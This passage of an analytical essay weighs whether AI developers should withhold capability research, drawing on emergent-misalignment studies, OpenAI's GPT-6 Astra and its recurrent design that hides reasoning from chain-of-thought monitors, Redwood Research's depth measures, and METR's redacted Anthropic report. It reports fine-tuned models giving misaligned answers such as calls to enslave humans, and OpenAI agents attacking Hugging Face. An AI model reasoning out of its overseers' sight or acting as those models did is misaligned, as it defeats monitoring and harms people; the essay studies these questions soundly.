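None of this shows that fear of accelerating AI has concentrated knowledge in a few firms. DeepMind's scientists described an effort to protect Google's competitive position. Albergotti traced the wider shift toward secrecy to the release of ChatGPT, after which leading companies began asking employees to keep results secret. The head of a major AI company looked at him as if he were crazy when he asked whether it would publish its discoveries.

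Even at Anthropic, concern about acceleration is hard to separate from competitive motives. The company said in its 2023 statement that it did not publish capabilities research because of acceleration, but Albergotti reported in February 2024 that the company was withholding such findings for competitive purposes. Both reasons may be sincere, and nobody outside the company knows how often the fear of acceleration alone has kept a finding secret.

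Computing power may matter more than secrecy of either kind. Brian Eastwood, writing for MIT Sloan, described research by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson on industry's growing lead over universities. Companies have more computing power and data, which also helps them hire talented researchers. A policy manager told Albergotti that even at Stanford, researchers often complained that they lacked the computing power for their doctoral theses.

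Secrecy can multiply the advantage a company gets from a larger budget. Suppose a university can spend $1 million on training a model and a company can spend $1 billion. If a method that halves the cost of training is published, both can do twice as much training, and the company's advantage stays at 1,000 to 1. If the company keeps the method secret, its advantage rises to 2,000 to 1. One secret therefore matters much less than the difference in budgets. But if the company keeps ten such methods secret and their effects multiply, secrecy increases its advantage by another factor of about 1,000, as much as the difference in budgets does.

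In practice, the savings from different methods often overlap, so multiplying them may overstate the total. The calculation also treats all research as a contest to train the largest model, but a university can learn a good deal from a published method by testing it on a small model. Researchers at Berkeley, for example, weren't able to build a rival to DeepSeek's R1, but after DeepSeek published its paper on R1, they used about $30 of computing power to reproduce some of the behaviour the paper described in a small model that played a number game.

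Publication can help companies that already have money more than it helps universities. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer helped OpenAI develop the GPT models and become one of Google's main competitors. That spread knowledge beyond one firm, but universities still could not train models on the same scale. Open publication may be better at preventing a monopoly than at closing the gap between companies and universities.

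Withholding does not always favour the largest firms. When a university publishes a capability finding, frontier developers can apply it immediately on a larger scale and need not publish anything in return. A university that withheld the finding might slightly reduce the companies' advantage, though this is an unattractive remedy because it would also deprive other universities. The objection is strongest against a frontier developer that keeps using what it withholds.

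In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which itself contributes to the concentration of knowledge, urged American lawmakers to fund large-scale public computing. He argued that otherwise "a really narrow set of actors" would hold insights that were hard to publish. The previous month, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged resources to the National AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives academics and startups free computing power. Such programmes address the difference in budgets, but a university with more computing power may still waste it rediscovering what a company already knows.

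### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some concentration might help if advanced AI is dangerous, because restraint is harder to agree on when there are more rivals, as Bostrom pointed out. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement to pause, the chance that all of them keep it is about 73 per cent with three developers and 35 per cent with ten.

The calculation assumes that secrecy doesn't change each developer's chance of keeping the agreement. Secrecy could lower that chance, because a developer that cannot tell what its rivals know has more reason to suspect they are about to overtake it. If suspicion lowered the chance to 70 per cent for each of three developers, all three would keep the agreement only 34 per cent of the time, no better than the group of ten.

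Withholding findings may also fail to keep knowledge within a few firms. *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Fable and Mythos, and that open models were less than a year behind. If he is right, the leading companies already have close rivals despite years of commercial secrecy.

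A lead also improves safety only if the company that holds it uses it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. A company with that policy gains little safety from a short lead unless its rivals also agree to stop. People outside the company lose access to the withheld knowledge whether or not anyone ever pauses.

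## Does safety research depend on published capability methods?

Some of the outsiders who lose access to withheld findings are safety researchers. People who withhold capability findings hope that slower progress will give safety researchers more time. Critics answer that extra time does little for researchers who cannot see how the most advanced systems work. If safety research needs the same papers that speed up capabilities, withholding them slows safety research too.

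### What outsiders need

Safety researchers outside frontier developers may want to know how a developer built and trained a system, including its architecture, training method and data. Without this knowledge, they can observe a model misbehaving but often can't find the cause. They also can't predict the dangers of a new design before a company starts using it.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can read the numbers the model computes as it answers, which is the basis of interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. They can also retrain the model in ways its developer would not allow. Without the weights, outside researchers can do little interpretability work on that model, and they can retrain it only through whatever service the developer sells.

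Published safety results include tests that reveal dangerous behaviour and techniques that reduce it. If developers kept these to themselves, a company with a weak safety team could not copy them from a company with a strong one.

Outside replication tests whether a safety result holds in other models and whether researchers not paid by the developer can reproduce it. An effect found in one model may be an accident of how that model was trained, so without replication nobody knows how far to trust the result.

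A developer that withholds only capability findings withholds knowledge of how it builds systems, but it can still publish safety results and sometimes release weights. If it wants to hide a new architecture, it has to withhold the weights too, because nobody can run a model without knowing its structure. Training methods are easier to hide, since finished weights reveal much less about them.

### Emergent misalignment

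In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not the cause.

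Betley's team retrained GPT-4o through a service OpenAI sells, without having the model's weights or knowing how OpenAI had trained it. The team also repeated the experiment on open models, where the effect was clearest in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Researchers needed open weights to explain the effect. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues retrained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the retrained models' answers were misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent, up from 67 per cent in the earlier open-model version. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. In a companion study, they found a pattern of internal activity that went with the misaligned answers. Suppressing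 it also made models trained on other bad data behave much better. They could not have looked for that pattern through a retraining service, which returns only answers.

Both teams retrained open models cheaply using low-rank adaptation, a capability method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. Someone worried about acceleration hazard could have argued for withholding the method, since it lets more people adapt models at low cost. Without it, the safety experiments would probably still have gone ahead in some form, because other cheap methods already existed, but fewer small groups could have afforded them.

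OpenAI researchers also studied the effect inside GPT-4o and reported in June 2025 that retraining on a few hundred harmless examples could undo it. Closed developers can therefore do this kind of research on their own models even when capability findings are withheld, but withholding them affects people outside the company.

### Open weights and safety research

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks open weights help safety research by outsiders somewhat more than they help the rest of the field. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) pointed out that outsiders can retrain an open model however they like, study a version that never refuses a request, and examine its internal activity. He also expected open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do.

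He mainly considered misuse, specifically models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by adding a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thought release was probably better on balance, because he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thought even a modest reduction in that risk would outweigh the deaths. But he declined to campaign for release, because the expected number of deaths was large and the benefit was uncertain.

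Little of this supports publishing capability findings. A paper on a training method doesn't give researchers a model to examine. Greenblatt thought it was bad to release weights if they revealed an important algorithmic advance that other leading developers lacked, though he thought most companies already leaked so much that this was rarely a deciding factor. A person can therefore favour open weights for safety research and still want to withhold new methods.

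He also expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times. That point may be near. According to the forum post on Fable 5, he estimated that Mythos had made Anthropic's research 1.55 times faster, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that large open models had done much for safety, having found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The commenter thought these researchers mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Others replied that people did use 70-billion-parameter models and that larger ones would become more useful as the tools improved. The open-model work on emergent misalignment fits the commenter's account, since a 32-billion-parameter model was enough to show the effect. If most outside safety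 research can use small models built with familiar methods, a frontier developer does little to hinder it by keeping its newest method secret.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

That conclusion fails when a new method creates a new danger, because a small model built the old way won't have it. The clearest recent example concerns the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works through a problem. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

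At the start of September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that part of the model used a design called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explained the design in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. An ordinary transformer passes data once through each layer before writing the next piece of text. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, first passes the data through the same block of layers several times. This lets the model do more work between one word and the next, and nobody can read the intermediate results.

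Kahn also mentioned studies in which looped models used 50 to 90 per cent less computing power to match ordinary ones. Recurrent depth is therefore a capability finding, and the same feature that makes it efficient worries safety researchers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details. According to Mint, the company admitted that it could not monitor Astra as well as the previous model.

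Outsiders had to infer the design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the day after the first report, contains a guess of three or four loops, based on the press report and Pachocki's statement. It also reproduces questions from Greenblatt that no outsider could answer, including whether OpenAI had a setting it could later turn up to make the same model do far more hidden reasoning with little or no retraining. On 9 September, after the release, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka was still referring to rumours about the architecture in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka pointed out elsewhere that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its work out of sight.

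Published looped models offered a partial substitute. According to the forum post, Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, could run with 64 loops, while the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, used two. This suggests that a few loops may be most efficient. But the comparison came from a summary that the AI model Fable wrote for the post's author, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the pattern held for a model as large as Astra.

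#### Measuring hidden reasoning

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to measure how much a model can reason without writing anything readable. Building on work by researchers at Google DeepMind, it counts the steps in the longest chain of computation between one readable output and the next, where each step combines two numbers into one. Adding *n* numbers counts as about log₂ *n* steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

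Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, takes at most 1,954 steps. Twenty-two layers look at a limited stretch of text and take at most 73 steps each, four layers look at the whole text and take at most 79 each, and producing the output takes 32 more (22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954). Anyone can check this total because Google published the number, width and type of the layers. Redwood Research found no open reasoning model above 17,000 steps. For closed models, it could only say that it would be surprised to see more than twice that.

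DeepSeek's published design details also let Redwood Research find a fault in the measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored much higher than similar models because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive calculations of 100 steps, adding 12,200 steps in total. Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't conceal any reasoning, and the high score was a false alarm. Outsiders could not tell whether the same score from a closed model reflected a harmless quirk or a real danger.

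The same analysis suggests why doubling a model's depth matters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Redwood Research expects the depth of ordinary models to grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. It thought Astra might be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which would equal roughly three and a half to five and a half years of that growth in one step. It said the cause of Astra's lower monitorability was unclear.

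Outsiders with paid access can still measure what a model does. One tester gave several models long chains of arithmetic with written reasoning switched off. In the versions designed to rule out shortcuts, Astra handled chains about three times as long as the other models could. The test could not show whether Astra's architecture, size or training was responsible. The tester also tried to include Anthropic's Fable models, but Anthropic blocked the requests.

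Astra is stronger evidence for the critics than emergent misalignment is. Outsiders could see that something had changed, but they could not explain it or estimate how far OpenAI might take it. However, publishing the full design would have made the technique easier to copy, and several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it.

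### A dispute among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether to withhold their own findings. Their work sometimes helps advance AI capabilities too, so they face the same choice as a developer with a new training method.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, called in 2020 for a shared policy on hazardous findings. She knew of no rules that research groups had published or agreed on together, though some groups might have had their own. She thought most results should be public while no single group was likely to reach safe advanced AI alone, because until then the work was a collective effort. The case for secrecy would grow once one group might manage it. She suggested judging a result by how much progress it made towards advanced AI, how practical it was and how surprising it was. One researcher replied that no policy could anticipate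 every new idea, and that authors should instead consult a few senior colleagues so that the least cautious person would not decide alone.

Tamsin Leake went much further in 2024 and asked alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argued that publishing speeds up capability research more than alignment research. Capability researchers are more numerous and better funded, so they gain more from a shared idea. Alignment is also harder, and more of its steps have to be done in order, so extra readers speed it up less. Leake accepted that silence would make alignment research more difficult, but thought this was better than helping capability researchers succeed before alignment researchers do.

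Other researchers answered that few alignment researchers have ideas that would help capabilities much. They argued that companies already have plenty of untested ideas but don't know which ones work, and that people think less well when they are afraid to talk. But one of them made an exception for an inexpensive algorithmic trick that experiments have shown to improve training. Such a trick is clearly a capability finding, so at least one of Leake's critics was defending openness only about alignment research.

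The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research, decided in 2018 to keep most new results internal unless it had a reason to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay from 2023, quotes someone involved who later thought MIRI had been "overly cautious". MIRI had feared that its way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI, but had too little evidence for this.

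The essay makes the best case for publishing. Its author argues that nobody can learn to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build one. The most promising alignment work will therefore tend to have uses in capabilities research, and researchers who avoid such work may miss the approach that would have succeeded. Withholding alignment research also keeps it from the people building advanced systems, who need it most, and the author thinks it slows AI progress only slightly.

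A commenter on the essay gave the best case for not publishing. Suppose an alignment researcher has an idea that matters only if it is true, and that, if true, others will have to discover on the way to advanced AI. The researcher can keep working on it privately and discuss it openly once someone else has published it. Little is lost if the idea is false, and if it is true, safety researchers can still start using it before advanced AI arrives.

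This plan depends on the other discoverer publishing the idea. In 2026 the people most likely to find a valuable capability idea work for companies that keep such ideas secret, so a researcher who waits for them to publish may wait forever. Waiting also loses the safety work that other people could have done in the meantime. The plan works best for ideas that will soon appear in public papers, but publishing those ideas early speeds up the field least.

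Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took a middle position in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). They thought the decision should depend on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing a result widely when its capability value is low, and sharing it first with a few trusted people when that value is high.

Their worry had some basis, because one interpretability result helped capability researchers within months of its publication. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on induction heads to find out what an alternative to the transformer was missing, and designed a better version called H3. But H3 didn't displace the transformer,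 and interpretability researchers have used induction heads ever since.

### Who gains more from a publication?

Hobbhahn and Chan's advice requires some way to compare the two effects. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed such a comparison for misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where they asked when publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. In an appendix, they suggested extending the method to people who use research carelessly. One can apply it to acceleration hazard by treating developers who build more capable AI without adequate safety as the attackers, and people working to make AI safe as the defenders.

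The effect of publishing then depends on what each side would know without it. Frontier developers have large research teams and may already have the finding, in which case publishing it mainly informs outsiders, including safety researchers. If only one company has it, publication also helps that company's rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe add that researchers should disregard the possibility that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A safety researcher who waits for somebody else to publish does badly on this test, because if everyone waited, nobody would publish.

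The effect of publishing a finding also depends on who can apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Small university groups are in that zone for low-rank adaptation. A frontier developer gains less from the technique because it can afford to retrain a whole model. A method for coordinating 100,000 chips in one training run is nearly useless to a university but valuable to a rival developer. Findings that make small experiments cheaper are therefore the best candidates for publication on safety grounds.

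Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, for misuse, publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. One reason was that many attacks exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason applies poorly to safety techniques for frontier models, which need to reach only the few companies that train those models. Those companies may still reject a technique if it makes their models slower or more expensive.

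Directly comparing a paper's contributions to capability and safety can easily mislead, because the two progress at different rates. Suppose the field produces ten units of capability progress and one unit of safety progress a month. A paper that contributes five units of capability and one of safety brings dangerous AI closer by half a month and the necessary safety work closer by a full month, so safety gains half a month overall.

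Leake's point about sequential steps can reverse the result. If other steps hold up the safety work and the paper saves only ten days of it, safety loses five days. People who agree about everything in a paper can therefore disagree about publishing it, because they have different views on how much faster safety research can go, which nobody has measured.

### Publishing the safety results alone

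Anthropic's stated policy is to withhold capabilities research while publishing most of its longer-term safety research. If that division works, the critics' objection is much weaker, because safety researchers would get what they need from publications that don't advance anyone's capabilities.

Publishing safety findings while withholding capability methods works well for much of the research outsiders do now. A developer can describe a test for deception, a monitoring technique or a surprising failure without explaining how it trained the model efficiently. Outsiders can then try the same thing on open models, as they did with emergent misalignment.

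Outside checking works less well when a safety claim rests on a secret design. For example, Pachocki's assurance about Astra compared its depth with GPT-4's, but OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders could not derive a figure from his comparison, replicate the result, or find a mistake in it.

A developer could disclose the property that matters for safety without publishing the method behind it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release began, asks companies to report the depth of their most capable models, ideally as a multiple of the depth of some open model. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. A depth figure might show that a company had found a way for its models to do much more hidden reasoning, but rivals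 would learn little from it about how. Redwood Research accepts that companies would still be sharing some intellectual property.

Companies had not gone that far by 2026, even with less sensitive information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all three companies belong to, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, other things being equal. Outsiders cannot tell how closely a company follows this advice unless it describes its architectures.

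Under selective disclosure, outsiders also learn only about the risks that somebody has thought to ask about. For instance, depth does not capture the danger of many AI agents passing unreadable internal data to one another, so Redwood Research proposed a separate measure for that. Outsiders with a full description of an architecture might notice a danger that nobody had listed. This is an advantage of publication, but its value is hard to estimate in advance, and rivals would read the same description.

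Late publication would solve only part of the problem. If a developer released an architecture paper after six months, when rivals had probably caught up, safety researchers could work out why a model had become harder to monitor, but the company might already be training the model's successor. Redwood Research wants reports to cover internal prototypes as well as released models, because a company loses less by abandoning an unsafe architecture early in its research. Outsiders first heard about Astra's design in the week OpenAI began releasing the model.

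## Who decides what is held back, and can outsiders check the reason?

Outsiders learned about GPT-6 Astra's unusual design from a press report, because OpenAI alone had decided how much to disclose. A developer that withholds a capability finding has at least as much freedom, since outsiders may not even know the finding exists. Critics object that "it would speed up AI" describes almost every good capability paper, so it doesn't help decide which papers to withhold. They also object that a company withholding findings for safety protects its trade secrets too, and outsiders can't tell which it mainly cares about.

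### Where to draw the line

Rules about dangerous biology can list what they cover. In 2012 the United States government adopted a policy on risky research that listed 15 germs and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ resistant to treatment. Because outsiders could read the list, they as well as the laboratory could argue about whether a project fell under the policy.

A similar list for acceleration hazard would be hard to write, because capability findings differ mainly in degree. One method cuts the cost of training by 2 per cent and another by 20 per cent, with no obvious point between them where harm begins. Suppose a company decides to withhold anything that would bring advanced AI forward by more than a week. One careful employee might estimate three days for a given paper and another three weeks, depending on how many rivals they expect to use the method and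 how much they think those rivals already know. No experiment would settle the disagreement, so whoever makes the final decision can choose the estimate that suits the company.

Authors also can't easily predict which papers will matter. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on machine translation, so a reviewer looking for work that would change the whole field could easily have let it through. A more cautious reviewer who stopped it would probably have stopped many other papers on new architectures too, most of which changed very little.

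A company could base its rule on something it can measure, such as withholding any method that cuts the computing power needed to train a frontier model by more than a fifth. This would make decisions less arbitrary and easier for employees to predict, and most university papers would fall outside the rule. But the rule would miss the method behind reasoning models, which made models more capable partly by having them use more computing power. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a withheld method had crossed the threshold, because only the company would have the measurements.

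### Two motives for the same decision

Companies that fear faster AI progress and companies that want to protect their profits will both keep a valuable training method secret, so outsiders can infer little about the motive from the secrecy. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be driven by safety or by profit, and that it would keep such a method secret nine times out of ten in either case. After learning that the company did so, the outsider should still consider the two motives equally likely.

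Outsiders can learn more from decisions where safety and profit conflict. Suppose a company driven by safety would delay a profitable product 30 per cent of the time, and one driven by profit would do so 5 per cent of the time. If an outsider initially considers both motives equally likely, seeing the company delay a product raises the chance that safety drives it from 50 to about 86 per cent. Anthropic's account of holding back Claude in 2022 is evidence of this kind in its favour. Reports that Google DeepMind held back unflattering comparisons of its models are evidence against Google DeepMind.

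When a lab withholds a training method, safety and self-interest usually both favor secrecy. This makes LeCun's accusation that Amodei exaggerates dangers to stay in control hard to prove or refute.

### Sutskever's email of 2016

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. Elon Musk, one of its founders, forwarded his colleagues a message from someone who thought open-sourcing AI was dangerous, with a link to a blog post by Scott Alexander, an early critic of OpenAI's plan to be open. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied on 2 January 2016 that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

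OpenAI published the email in March 2024, in a blog post responding to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its original mission.

Sutskever feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. The danger he described came from the system itself and did not depend on anyone using it as a weapon, so it differs from misuse hazard. His argument is closest to the race argument, in which published knowledge helps a less careful developer. He did not argue that publication would bring advanced AI too soon for everyone or mention trade secrets.

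He did mention OpenAI's own interests, but as a reason to be open. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Critics can fairly complain that the public heard about the ideal of openness but not that OpenAI expected the openness to end. OpenAI disclosed part of the plan in April 2018, when it said in its charter that it would probably publish less because of safety and security concerns. Neither the email nor the charter explained how anyone would know when to make that change.

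When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected that to change. Outsiders rarely hear an insider rank the two motives. OpenAI had no product in 2016, so the email from that year is evidence that it did not invent the safety argument to protect one. But by 2023 the company was using that argument to support a decision made mainly for competitive reasons.

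### GPT-2

OpenAI's best-known decision to withhold a model came in February 2019 and concerned GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published a paper about it and released a much smaller version, but kept back the full model, the training code and the training text. Its concern was misuse hazard, as it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

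The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI had handled the release but took no position on whether it was right to withhold the model. It objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without supporting them with a detailed analysis, while denying the public and academics access to the model. The group thought OpenAI had considered the risks of releasing the model but not the risks of withholding it.

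Other critics accused OpenAI of hype, and calling a model dangerous does also tell people that it is impressive. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, wrote that the company was spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce, even though other groups were building similar models. Some journalists had tried GPT-2 before most researchers could, and they published headlines asking whether it was too dangerous to release.

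OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released its full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That made the original fears look exaggerated, though for most of the nine months before the full release, people could misuse only the smaller versions.

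The Electronic Frontier Foundation's complaint applies equally to acceleration hazard. A developer that announces a finding is too important to publish, without giving any analysis, is also asking people to take its word. The charge of hype applies only if the developer makes such an announcement, since it gets no publicity from a finding it never mentions.

The GPT-2 release is a poor guide to how such a dispute might end. OpenAI could release the model in stages and look for spam or fake news after each one. A company that publishes a training method can't check for acceleration in the same way, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the paper. OpenAI had also published the capability finding itself, that a larger model trained on more text from the web could attempt many tasks without special training for them. Someone worried about acceleration would have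 been more concerned about that finding than about the weights OpenAI kept back.

### METR's report on Anthropic

A more recent dispute does concern the risk that publication speeds up AI progress. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after Anthropic had removed much of the evidence.

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs and forecasts for a future model. They estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they were very uncertain, and a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. The team was not unanimous.

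Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how test difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

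METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. It found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

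Some commentators took this to mean that Anthropic was protecting techniques that rivals could copy, but METR quoted a broader description. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions also included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A rival could not learn how to train a model from knowing which resources are unlikely to run out, but it might learn where to spend money. Physicists drew a similar lesson from the neutron measurements of 1939. METR found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

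Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

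Anthropic's reason for secrecy has no clear boundary, and it applies to much of the evidence people need to judge whether faster AI research is dangerous. The reason also becomes stronger as AI speeds up research more, because an explanation of how it does so is then more useful to rivals. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who cannot see that evidence have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR itself considered this far from ideal for such an important question.

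The redactions also renewed the charge of pretext, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted the timing and doubted that rapid gains on automatically checkable tests meant AI could soon direct its own improvement. A company can benefit when investors hear that its research is accelerating but cannot examine the evidence. Salvaggio also wrote that Anthropic had commissioned the report. ETV Bharat explained that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

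McCandlish was open about Anthropic's commercial motive, which he named first, but he did not say which redactions each reason accounted for. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if acceleration had been its only concern.

#### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

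METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Acceleration hazard does little to justify the gap between the public and private versions. Rivals already knew from the public version that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and they would not have learned how from the private central estimate of "about two". The public wording was consistent with that estimate, so the gap may reflect a choice of emphasis more than an attempt to mislead. Without METR's access, outsiders would not have known there was a gap.

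### Who controls an evaluator's report?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

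Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

In these talks, the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters did not report any worry about speeding up the field. A month later, Anthropic justified its redactions of METR's report partly by citing the danger of speeding up AI progress. Both concerns are reasons to withhold much of the same information, and one of Reuters' sources said that this information also overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

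A company can influence a report without redacting it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected their decisions about the report.

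Employees who talk to evaluators may also feel at risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this.

Researchers had already set out their own terms on 18 September, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October, more than 200 people had signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation. Under their terms, companies could redact findings and evidence only for a limited time, and only to protect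 critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

The signatories accepted a good deal of secrecy. They didn't list faster AI progress as a ground for redaction, although a company might claim that it falls under public safety. The protection for intellectual property would also let a company hide a valuable method for a while without making a safety argument. The time limit is the bigger constraint. Once rivals have a method, publishing it gives away little commercial advantage and speeds them up very little, so a company that still refused to publish would need another reason.

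### What an outside reviewer could test

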